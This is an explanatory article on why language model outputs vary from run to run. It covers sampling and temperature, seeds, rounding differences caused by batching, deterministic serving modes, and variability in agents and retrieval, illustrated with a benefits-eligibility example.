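# Randomness in AI model outputs and its effect on human decisions

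## What randomness in a model is and what uncertainty it adds

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. People use these models to draft letters, summarise files, write software and get advice. A model can give different replies to the same question, even when it is worded identically. Often only the wording of the reply changes, but sometimes the substance does too, and someone who asks only once cannot tell from the reply that the model could have given a different one.

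A run is one execution of a model on a request. Run-to-run variability is the difference among the outputs of repeated runs on the same request. Before a run, a user cannot be sure which output the model will produce. Internal uncertainty is the part of this uncertainty that comes from randomness inside the system, rather than from the world or the wording of the question.

A caseworker in a benefits office might give a model the facts of a claim and ask whether the claimant is eligible. Over many runs on those facts, the model might answer "eligible" 70% of the time and "not eligible" 30% of the time. The caseworker runs the model once, reads one answer and remains responsible for the decision.

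### How a model produces text

A language model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model takes in all the text so far (the instructions, the question and whatever it has already produced) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token on the list.

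Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, work through a small case. A customer wants a refund, and the toy model has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, with a score of 2.5; escalate the case, 1.35; ask for clarification, 1.0; and deny the request, −1.0. A formula known as softmax turns such scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

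Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens on the list, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating, 14.2% for asking and 1.9% for denying.

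The software can choose a token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to their probabilities. In the refund case, sampling still produces a denial about once in fifty draws. To sample, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. It adds the token to the text, computes new scores for the longer text, and draws again until the reply is complete.

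Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token passages.

Randomness enters when an output is drawn from the probabilities the model has computed. The same model given the same text computes the same probabilities, provided the numerical conditions also stay the same. On shared servers they may not, which is a separate cause of variation. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to describe a model as inherently random. The same model can run with or without a random draw.

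Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text because it always picks the most likely next token, which gives developers a reason to keep the random draw. But sampling from the whole list occasionally picks a very improbable token, because there are thousands of them and their probabilities add up. Top-p sampling is a compromise. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$, discards the rest, rescales what remains and draws from that. In the refund case with $p$ at 0.9, looking up and escalating add up to only 83.9%, so asking for clarification stays in too. Denial, which had a probability of 1.9%, is discarded and can no longer be drawn.

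Sampling is repeatable in principle, because the "random" number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Two copies of a model that start from the same text, settings and seed compute the same probabilities and draw the same token. They then have the same text for the next step, so their outputs match to the end.

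Commercial services give weaker guarantees that the same seed will reproduce the same output. Cohere, which sells language models, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but that later updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Microsoft warns that replies can differ even when the seed and the reported system configuration both match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed option. A post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces and absent from another, though this is a user's observation, not a statement by OpenAI.

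Fixing the seed would do little to help the caseworker, even if it worked perfectly. About 70% of possible seeds lead to "eligible" and 30% to "not eligible". An office that always uses the same seed will get the same answer every time it submits the claim, but it won't know whether most other seeds would give that answer.

### What temperature does to the 70%

To see the effect of temperature on the caseworker's question, reduce the reply to a single choice between two tokens, "eligible" and "not eligible", with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. The odds are 7 to 3. Dividing both scores by $T$ raises these odds to the power $1/T$:

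$$\frac{p_T(\text{eligible})}{p_T(\text{not eligible})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the odds become 49 to 9 and "eligible" comes up about 84% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the exponent is one half, so the odds shrink to about 1.5 to 1 and the share falls to 60%. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting, and the output is "eligible" in 100% of runs.

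The model and its two scores are the same in all four cases. Setting the temperature to zero hides the model's split between the answers but does not remove it. A caseworker who submits the claim ten times at this setting gets "eligible" ten times and may well conclude that the answer is firm, but the ten answers would be identical whether the model splits 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. If the two answers tie exactly, greedy decoding typically picks the token with the lower number in the model's list, so the order of the vocabulary file would decide the answer.

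The same arithmetic shows why the 70% should not be read as the probability that the claimant qualifies. It is how often the model gives that output at one setting, and it changes to 84% or 60% when an engineer adjusts the setting, which has nothing to do with the claim. Researchers have to measure whether output frequencies correspond to how often the outputs are correct.

Users of many recent models cannot choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or top-p. For Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter says it accepts requests that include these settings but silently ignores the settings. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reproduces an error message stating that a temperature of 0.1 is not supported and that only the default of 1 is. Braintrust,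 which sells developer tools, says GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when the developer turns reasoning off. Google still offers the setting for Gemini 3 but strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0. For an office that wants consistent answers, silently ignoring the settings is probably the worst of these restrictions, because staff may believe they have switched sampling off.

### When reasoning comes before the answer

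Many current models generate intermediate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer, whereas the two-token picture assumes that the answer comes first. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer disable thinking on that model, and by default the service returns the thinking sections with their text left empty. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace is a sequence of tokens produced by the same loop as any other text. The random draws that settle the caseworker's answer may therefore occur hundreds of tokens before the word "eligible", in text that the caseworker never sees.

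This means that a model at zero temperature can give the less probable answer in every run. Suppose that the model can start its reasoning with any of four considerations, and that its first token determines which one it starts with and everything that follows. It starts with the claimant's savings 30% of the time and then concludes "not eligible". It starts with residence 25% of the time, working hours 25% and dependants 20%, and in each of these cases it concludes "eligible". Over many sampled runs, the output is still "eligible" 70% of the time. At zero temperature, however, the model always starts with savings, because that is the most probable single opening, and so always concludes "not eligible".

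| Temperature | Share of "eligible" when the answer comes first | Share of "eligible" when reasoning comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 65% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the majority answer more likely in one column and eliminates it in the other. In the latter, the favourable reasoning has more total probability, but that probability is split among three openings, so greedy decoding, which picks the most likely opening, picks an unfavourable one.

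Greedy decoding does not reliably find the most probable complete path, because it chooses one token at a time. For example, a first token with 60% probability might lead to two equally likely continuations, while another with 40% leads to only one. The most probable path then has a probability of 40%, but greedy decoding starts with the 60% token and ends on a path with a probability of 30%. Finding the most probable answer would require adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to each answer. There are too many possible paths for this to be practical, so the substitute is to run the model repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

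These percentages are illustrative and don't measure how often real models behave this way. But they show why we can't assume, as people often do, that the output at zero temperature is the model's "real" answer and everything else is noise around it.

### Chance, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Most of a caseworker's other reasons to be unsure would remain even if the model gave identical output every time. Decision theorists have long distinguished aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, illustrate both with a coin. The uncertainty about the result of a single toss is aleatory. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has epistemic uncertainty about its probability of landing heads, which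 more tosses will reduce.

*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) adapts this distinction to language models and adds a third category. It calls the aleatory kind "outcome variability". For example, the time it takes to drive from the southern tip of Manhattan to Columbus Circle depends on traffic, so a good reply gives a range, such as 20 to 45 minutes, because a single figure would be misleading. It calls the epistemic kind "model uncertainty", as when a user asks a model trained in 2023 about a car of the 2024 model year. The third category, "prompt ambiguity", covers questions that have no single right answer until they are clarified, such as a question about a car's fuel economy that doesn't specify city or motorway driving.

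A single benefits claim can involve all of these kinds of uncertainty. The claimant's hours next month may depend on shifts that the employer has not yet assigned. The model's training data may predate a change in the rules. The caseworker may have typed "lives with partner" where the rules distinguish a spouse from a flatmate. A range or a conditional answer would address the unassigned shifts, the current text of the rules would correct the outdated knowledge, and a question to the caseworker would clarify the ambiguous phrase.

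Prabhudesai and colleagues use sampling to detect the sources of uncertainty in the taxonomy, which does not list sampling itself as a source. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, four kinds of question about vehicles and driving: the cargo space of a car, without saying whether its rear seats were up or down; a fictional car; delivery times; and the well-documented length of a real vehicle. In one test they raised the temperature and collected 25 separate replies to a question. In another they looked at the probabilities of the five most likely tokens.

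The shapes of the distributions helped distinguish the types of question. Ambiguous questions tended to produce several peaks, and questions about the fictional car a low, even spread. Questions about delivery times tended to produce a hump around a plausible value, and those about the documented length a sharp spike. The probability of the chosen token alone was much less informative, partly because, as the researchers note, correct replies can have low probabilities and wrong ones high probabilities. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four templates and one superseded model, and the researchers expect real questions to mix the types.

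Internal uncertainty is distinct from the uncertainty caused by missing knowledge or an ambiguous phrase, though both of these can spread out a model's answers. At zero temperature the spread disappears, but the rules the model relies on are still out of date and the phrase is still ambiguous. At a temperature of 1, the random draw decides whether the caseworker reads "eligible" or "not eligible", even though nothing about the claimant differs between the two runs. Missing knowledge or ambiguity may explain why the model splits 70 to 30, but the draw adds uncertainty about which answer the caseworker sees.

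The model's next answer is like a single coin toss. The 70% is like the bias of an unfamiliar coin, which the caseworker does not know but could learn by running the model more often. Few sources of uncertainty in a benefits office are so easy to examine. A caseworker cannot, for example, rerun next month's shifts. But a caseworker who runs the model only once faces the toss and the unknown bias together, and Dent and colleagues observe that for a single toss the distinction may make no practical difference.

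### Other meanings of "internal uncertainty"

The phrase "internal uncertainty" has no settled meaning, and works on quite different subjects use it or something close to it. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022), which is about software that plans by breaking large tasks into smaller ones, separates internal from external sources of uncertainty. Internal sources lie in the person or machine carrying out the plan and include unpredictable behaviour, varying capabilities and malfunction. External sources lie in the surroundings. A language model's random draw would count as an internal source, but so would a broken sensor or a person's fatigue.

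Dent and colleagues reproduce a list by the decision analyst Simon French in which "internal uncertainties about ourselves" are doubts in the minds of the people deciding. These include doubts about unclear wording, unsettled values, social and ethical questions, and how much modelling is enough. The caseworker's doubt about what a fair reading of the rules requires would fall under this heading, but the random draw would not.

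In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott (2025) argues that uncertainty is a valuable component of human judgment in much public-sector decision-making, and that minimising it can be undesirable. A caseworker who is unsure can look for the fact that would settle the matter or ask a colleague. Sampling only picks one of the model's possible outputs at random, so the same defence does not apply to it.

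The term "model uncertainty" also varies in meaning. Prabhudesai and colleagues use it to mean a lack of knowledge. *The Prompt War* (2025), a study of how a model scores proposals for military intervention, ran each scenario 100 times and used the standard deviation of the scores as its measure of "model uncertainty". The standard deviation was about 2.1 points higher where victory was likely and about 1.8 points higher where domestic support was high, while the number of casualties made almost no difference. This pattern does not obviously reflect what the model had or had not learned, so a reader who took "model uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge would misunderstand the result.

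### Randomness in training and changes by the provider

Sampling introduces chance when a model is used, but chance also plays a part earlier, when a developer trains the model. Training typically starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many examples in a shuffled order. Some techniques add more randomness. Dropout, for instance, randomly sets some of the network's internal signals to zero during training, and developers normally turn it off when the model is in use. Once training ends, the results of this chance stay fixed in the model.

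A developer who trained a model twice from different random starting points could end up with two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Machine learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 past claims correctly. If they never make a mistake on the same claim, they disagree about 200 claimants, and the outcome for those people depends on which model the developer happened to release. The caseworker cannot discover this by running the released model again, because it might output "eligible" every time even though the other model would have output "not eligible" every time.

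A third cause of differing answers is a change to the model behind the service. OpenAI tells developers that it sometimes changes the configuration of its models, and its interface returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the configuration does. Companies also withdraw models. Anthropic regularly retires older ones, according to its page *Model deprecations*, and applications that rely on them may need updating.

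Replacing a model can change the default settings as well as the model's behaviour. The setting that controls how much the model reasons defaults to high on Claude Opus 5 but to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic says the newer model tends to reason more per turn at any given level. An office that changed only the model's name in its software would therefore also change how much reasoning goes into each answer.

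To a caseworker, a change of model can look the same as random variation in one model's answers. If a claim came back "eligible" in March and "not eligible" in September, the model may be unchanged and give the second answer 30% of the time, or a new model with different odds may have replaced it. Repeated runs in September measure only the September model. If the provider has retired the March model and the office kept only its answer, more runs can't show what the odds were in March.

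## Why answers can differ even with sampling switched off

On most servers, the same request can produce different texts even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

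All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 distinct texts therefore resulted from replies diverging again later.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, for example, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 rounds from 1,253.4 to 1,250.

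Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the computer first adds 0.1 to a number with 21 digits. A standard double-precision number holds only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost and the subtraction gives zero. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. In a less extreme case, Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

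A language model computes its token scores using many additions, typically in 16-bit formats that keep only a few significant digits. Doing the additions in a different order can therefore change the last digits of a score.

### How other people's requests change the order

The usual explanation for these differences used to be parallel hardware. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a calculation among many cores. If each core added its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order would vary from run to run, and so would the rounding. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) writes that he believed this explanation "like many others" until he read the Thinking Machines Lab post.

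Horace He objects that a GPU can repeat a calculation exactly. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gave results identical down to the last bit. Some programs let cores add their results in whatever order they finish, but calculating a model's token scores normally involves no such step. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it returns exactly the same results.

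To save time, a server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up the additions according to batch size. A large batch has enough work for each core to calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial totals at the end. It might add 1,000 terms straight through in a large batch but in four blocks of 250 in a small one, and the two results can round differently.

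A caseworker's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their requests change how the computer groups its additions, although their text does not enter the caseworker's request. A system without this dependence is called batch-invariant. The problem also affects servers that run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, because their batches vary too.

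Batch size is the best-known cause. Qin, Du and colleagues point out in *Vosti* (2026) that a server can also regroup the additions when it processes a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or when it reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Even batch-invariant software can give different results on different GPU designs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

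### From a rounding difference to a different answer

At zero temperature, a small change in the scores affects the output only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the tie has to be. They ran a small model over 32,640 token positions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The leading token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, equivalent to a split closer than about 51.2% to 48.8% if those were the only two tokens. Repeating the runs without batching changed no leading tokens, so batching was the cause.

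The leading token changed less often at higher numerical precision. In a separate comparison of number formats on the same model, it changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, at 45 in a 16-bit format with finer steps, and at none in a 32-bit format.

The caseworker's split of 70% to 30% corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. If the model gave its answer first, rounding would rarely reverse it. But a model that reasons first may produce hundreds of tokens before its answer, and rounding at a near-tie in any of them can change the reasoning that follows. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, about 61% of 500-token replies would contain at least one flip.

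Once two replies differ by one token, the rest of their text rarely matches, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a Llama model from Meta one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

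Most of these differences affect only the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes to individual answers were not visible in the average.

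Answers seem to be more sensitive to batch size and hardware on harder problems with longer reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the batch size, GPU count and GPU version while keeping greedy decoding. According to the summary of their results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations, and reasoning models' outputs diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens.

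### Noise in the token probabilities

Comparing texts reveals a rounding difference only when it changes a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead. They ran ten exam questions on four models and four types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the replies diverged.

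About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noticeable variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. The softmax formula accounts for this. If one token's score changes by a small amount $\Delta z$, its probability $p$ changes by about

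$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but moves a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. The results were similar for models from different companies and for sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much their text varies mainly because some have more uncertain tokens or write longer replies.

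They also argue that rounding noise is likely to matter when sampling is on, but its effect on the odds may be small in practice. An increase of 0.1 in the score would raise the probability of the caseworker's "eligible" from 70% to about 72%, whereas the random draw can already change the answer from "eligible" to "not eligible". The experiments measured probabilities, not how often sampled answers changed.

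The evidence on batch size is mixed. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost the same amount in batches of 2 and 64 on their small model. The latter also found that the variation can happen to disappear at particular text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on the gap between the top two scores. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap at more than half of the positions in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. An office that tested its system on documents of only one length could easily conclude that its answers were repeatable, then find that they varied at other lengths.

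### Making the computation repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but this loses the large speedup from batching. Another is to use 32-bit numbers throughout, which removed every flip in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test but takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

Thinking Machines Lab instead made the operations batch-invariant by fixing the order of addition. For example, the software always splits a sum of 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many requests are in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model that normally took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

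SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, soon added a deterministic mode based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, in tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. The average slowdown was about 34% in the two fastest configurations, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

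Heavier workloads can make the slowdown much larger. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode. The equivalent mode of vLLM, another open-source server program, took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The slowdowns were largest on servers whose queues kept growing.

These modes don't always work, either. Qin and colleagues compared the complete set of token scores under different batch sizes, prompt splits and uses of stored results. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tried matched every time. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A score mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text, but it means the mode cannot guarantee the same text. Vosti, the researchers' own system, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes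 with a computer-checked proof. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Newer methods try to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size so that the order of addition stays the same, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant computation. Detent keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the values that determine which routine the software uses. Xin and colleagues report that it takes only 4% to 17% longer per token than normal operation. A slowdown that small would remove most of the performance objection to deterministic serving, though the figures come from the system's developers, and the outputs match only within one deployment with the same settings.

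Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant computation slows down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable result. In their test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable result, SGLang's deterministic mode cut this to 415 tokens per second.

An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens in the normal way but holds them back. It then recomputes a fixed number of them together, always with the same order of addition. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking is quick because the GPU can process all the tokens being checked at once, whereas it has to generate them one by one.

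When one of the 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. On the worst workload, it had to recompute about 11% of the tokens. The method makes most sense when few requests need determinism. Xin and colleagues ported it to a newer version of SGLang and found no changed outputs in 87,916 comparisons. However, when every request had to be deterministic, its median response time was about four to five times that of Detent.

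Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. They gave a small model extra training with a penalty whenever its top two scores were too close together. Compared with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems, this cut flips by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of replies that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. The share of correct answers also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

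The penalty makes near-ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and it doesn't change the rounding. The researchers accept that their method cannot make outputs deterministic. They trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters, and the benefit in mathematics did not extend to programming. The penalty looks like the weakest of these remedies, since users would get less accurate answers and still couldn't rely on getting the same answer twice.

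### What a customer of a hosted model can control

A customer using a company's online service chooses the model, the wording of the request and whatever settings the company accepts. The company controls the batches, the server software and the GPUs. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can turn on a deterministic mode and keep the software version and hardware fixed. The caseworker's office can do this only if it runs its own server.

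A seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. Suppose "eligible" has a probability of 0.70, so that any draw from 0 to 0.70 gives "eligible". A draw of 0.705 then gives "not eligible". If a different batch size shifts the probability of "eligible" to 0.71, the same draw gives "eligible".

OpenAI therefore promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. It says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the settings and the system fingerprint all match, and that the numerical configuration behind the fingerprint may change a few times a year. Microsoft says longer replies are generally less repeatable. This fits the numerical explanation, because every extra token is another chance of a near-tie.

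A fixed seed can fail to reproduce an output even on a server in deterministic mode. SGLang's deterministic mode calculates the random part of each draw from the seed, and the result should not depend on the batch. Yet Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. The outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling.

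### What determinism leaves untouched

Qin and colleagues define inference as deterministic when the same prompt, model, configuration and starting state of the sampler always produce the same output. A reworded question is a different prompt, so a deterministic system may answer it differently. If the caseworker writes "shares a home with partner" instead of "lives with partner", the model could consistently answer "eligible" to one version and "not eligible" to the other.

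A repeatable answer can also be wrong, and Qin and colleagues say that their definition does not cover correctness. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every level of load. With Qwen3-30B, it answered 93.63% of the problems correctly and got the other 84 or so wrong every time.

Two deterministic systems can also disagree. At the two higher levels of load, Detent answered seven more problems correctly than SGLang's deterministic mode did with the same model. The difference is too small to show that either system is more accurate, but it means some answers depended on which fixed order of addition the engineers had chosen. If the answer to the caseworker's claim depended on a near-tie, one system could always answer "eligible" and the other always "not eligible".

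## How a small difference becomes a different action in an AI agent

When a language model answers a caseworker, the caseworker can reject a bad answer before acting on it. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out by calling a tool (such as a database search or a payment system), the model reads the result, and the loop continues until the task ends. A different token can therefore change what the software does, possibly before anyone has read the model's output.

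### From a token to an action

Hydari and Iqbal describe one round of this loop as a chain:

$$\text{state} \to \text{output} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{new state}$$

The state is everything the system has available: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the tools, and outside conditions such as the contents of a database. The model generates an output from the state. The software parses this output, converting the text into an action. The action returns an observation, which becomes part of the state for the next round.

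In the refund example, the model might output a call to the tool "lookup_order" for order A173, or a call to "escalate_case" with the reason "refund dispute". With the toy probabilities given earlier, about 64 of every 100 identical messages would lead to a lookup and about 20 to an escalation. Suppose the order record shows that the parcel never arrived. If the agent looks up the order, it has this fact in its state and can issue the refund within minutes. If it escalates the case instead, the customer waits for a staff member, and the agent may never read the record.

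A difference can also occur inside a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for records marked "active" with one for records marked "active" or "pending". Both queries work, and a reader could not tell from either result that the other query was possible.

Two runs of an agent can diverge in any round. If, for illustration, they had a 95% chance of taking the same action in each round, they would still be on the same path after 20 rounds only about 36% of the time. Different paths can lead to the same outcome, though. A customer whose case is escalated in one run may get the same refund, only a day later.

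### Where variation enters and what can reproduce it

Hydari and Iqbal locate variation at other layers besides sampling and serving, the two causes described so far. The table lists what could reproduce each layer's contribution to a past run. A snapshot is a saved copy of data as it stood at one moment. A recording is the saved result of a step, which software can play back instead of running the step again.

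| Layer | Example in the refund case | Does a seed reproduce it? | Does a snapshot or recording reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The draw picks "escalate" | Often, if the model, input and settings also match | A recording of the model's output does |
| Serving | Other customers' requests change the rounding | No | A recording of the model's output does |
| Retrieved context | The search finds an older refund policy | No | Yes, if it includes the exact text the model received |
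| Parsing and retries | A timeout triggers a second attempt | No | Sometimes, if the software version, application state and timing also match |
| Live tools | The order's status has changed since morning | No | Yes, with a copy of the database or the recorded tool results |

Fixing a model's random seed does not control what its tools return, such as the results of a query to an order database. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in these results can lead an agent to act differently even when the model uses no random draw. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model running alone on a local machine repeats exactly when the seed is fixed. For hosted models, it measures how often the replayed actions match the original ones.

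Replaying a recording of an agent's run reconstructs what happened. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six recorded agent failures with simulated model calls and got identical results in 20 repetitions. But a replay can't show how often the agent would fail if it ran again, because the model doesn't generate new outputs.

If the model is allowed to choose again, it may send different requests to its tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of tool responses is not enough in that case. For example, if the recorded run looked up order A173 and the new one escalates the case, the recording contains no response to the escalation. The paper also advises resetting any data that the tools can modify. Otherwise, if one run issues a refund, the next might find that the customer has already received it.

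### When the same search finds different documents

Many agents search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search returns different documents, the model's input is different before it produces its first token.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such searches are. They generated 1,060 artificial company documents, wrote 50 questions about them, and ran every question 20 times through three search methods. The first was BM25, a standard keyword search. The second was their own system, which selects approved documents by tags. The third converted texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together, and used an index called HNSW to find nearby texts without checking every document.

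The keyword search and the tags returned the same documents every time. The HNSW search returned different documents for 40 of the 50 questions. The agreement score for two results is the number of documents they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of three documents with two in common score 0.5. The average score for HNSW was 0.61, and the score on the worst question was 0.21.

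The 40 out of 50 may well not be typical, because the researchers rebuilt the index after every five repetitions, adding the documents in a new order each time, and used a low setting for search effort. The first author's company develops ContextNest, the competing method in the test. But keyword search, which the company did not invent, was as stable as ContextNest, so the result gives no particular reason to buy the company's product.

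In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) found that approximate searches of this kind can return identical results on every run if the index does not change. When they added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, roughly 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in the same relative order, and other documents replaced the rest. Much of the variation in the ContextNest test therefore probably came from rebuilding the index. An office could avoid that variation by saving a snapshot of its index.

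Users of a live service don't have this option. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit discussions, and repeated each three times. They traced most of the variation between answers to retrieval, so a perfectly repeatable model would have removed less than half of it.

Retrieval, like a model's answers, can be repeatable and still wrong. In another test by Sulpovar and colleagues, a keyword search over current and archived files retrieved an outdated technical standard, and the model confidently answered with the old rule.

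### Where two runs separate

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two agent programs (the software that runs the loop) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

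Two runs of the same task usually began to differ within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview, a model with extra training for programming, the median position of the first different token was 5 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, which switches off the random draw, the runs still differed, but the median position was later, at 56.

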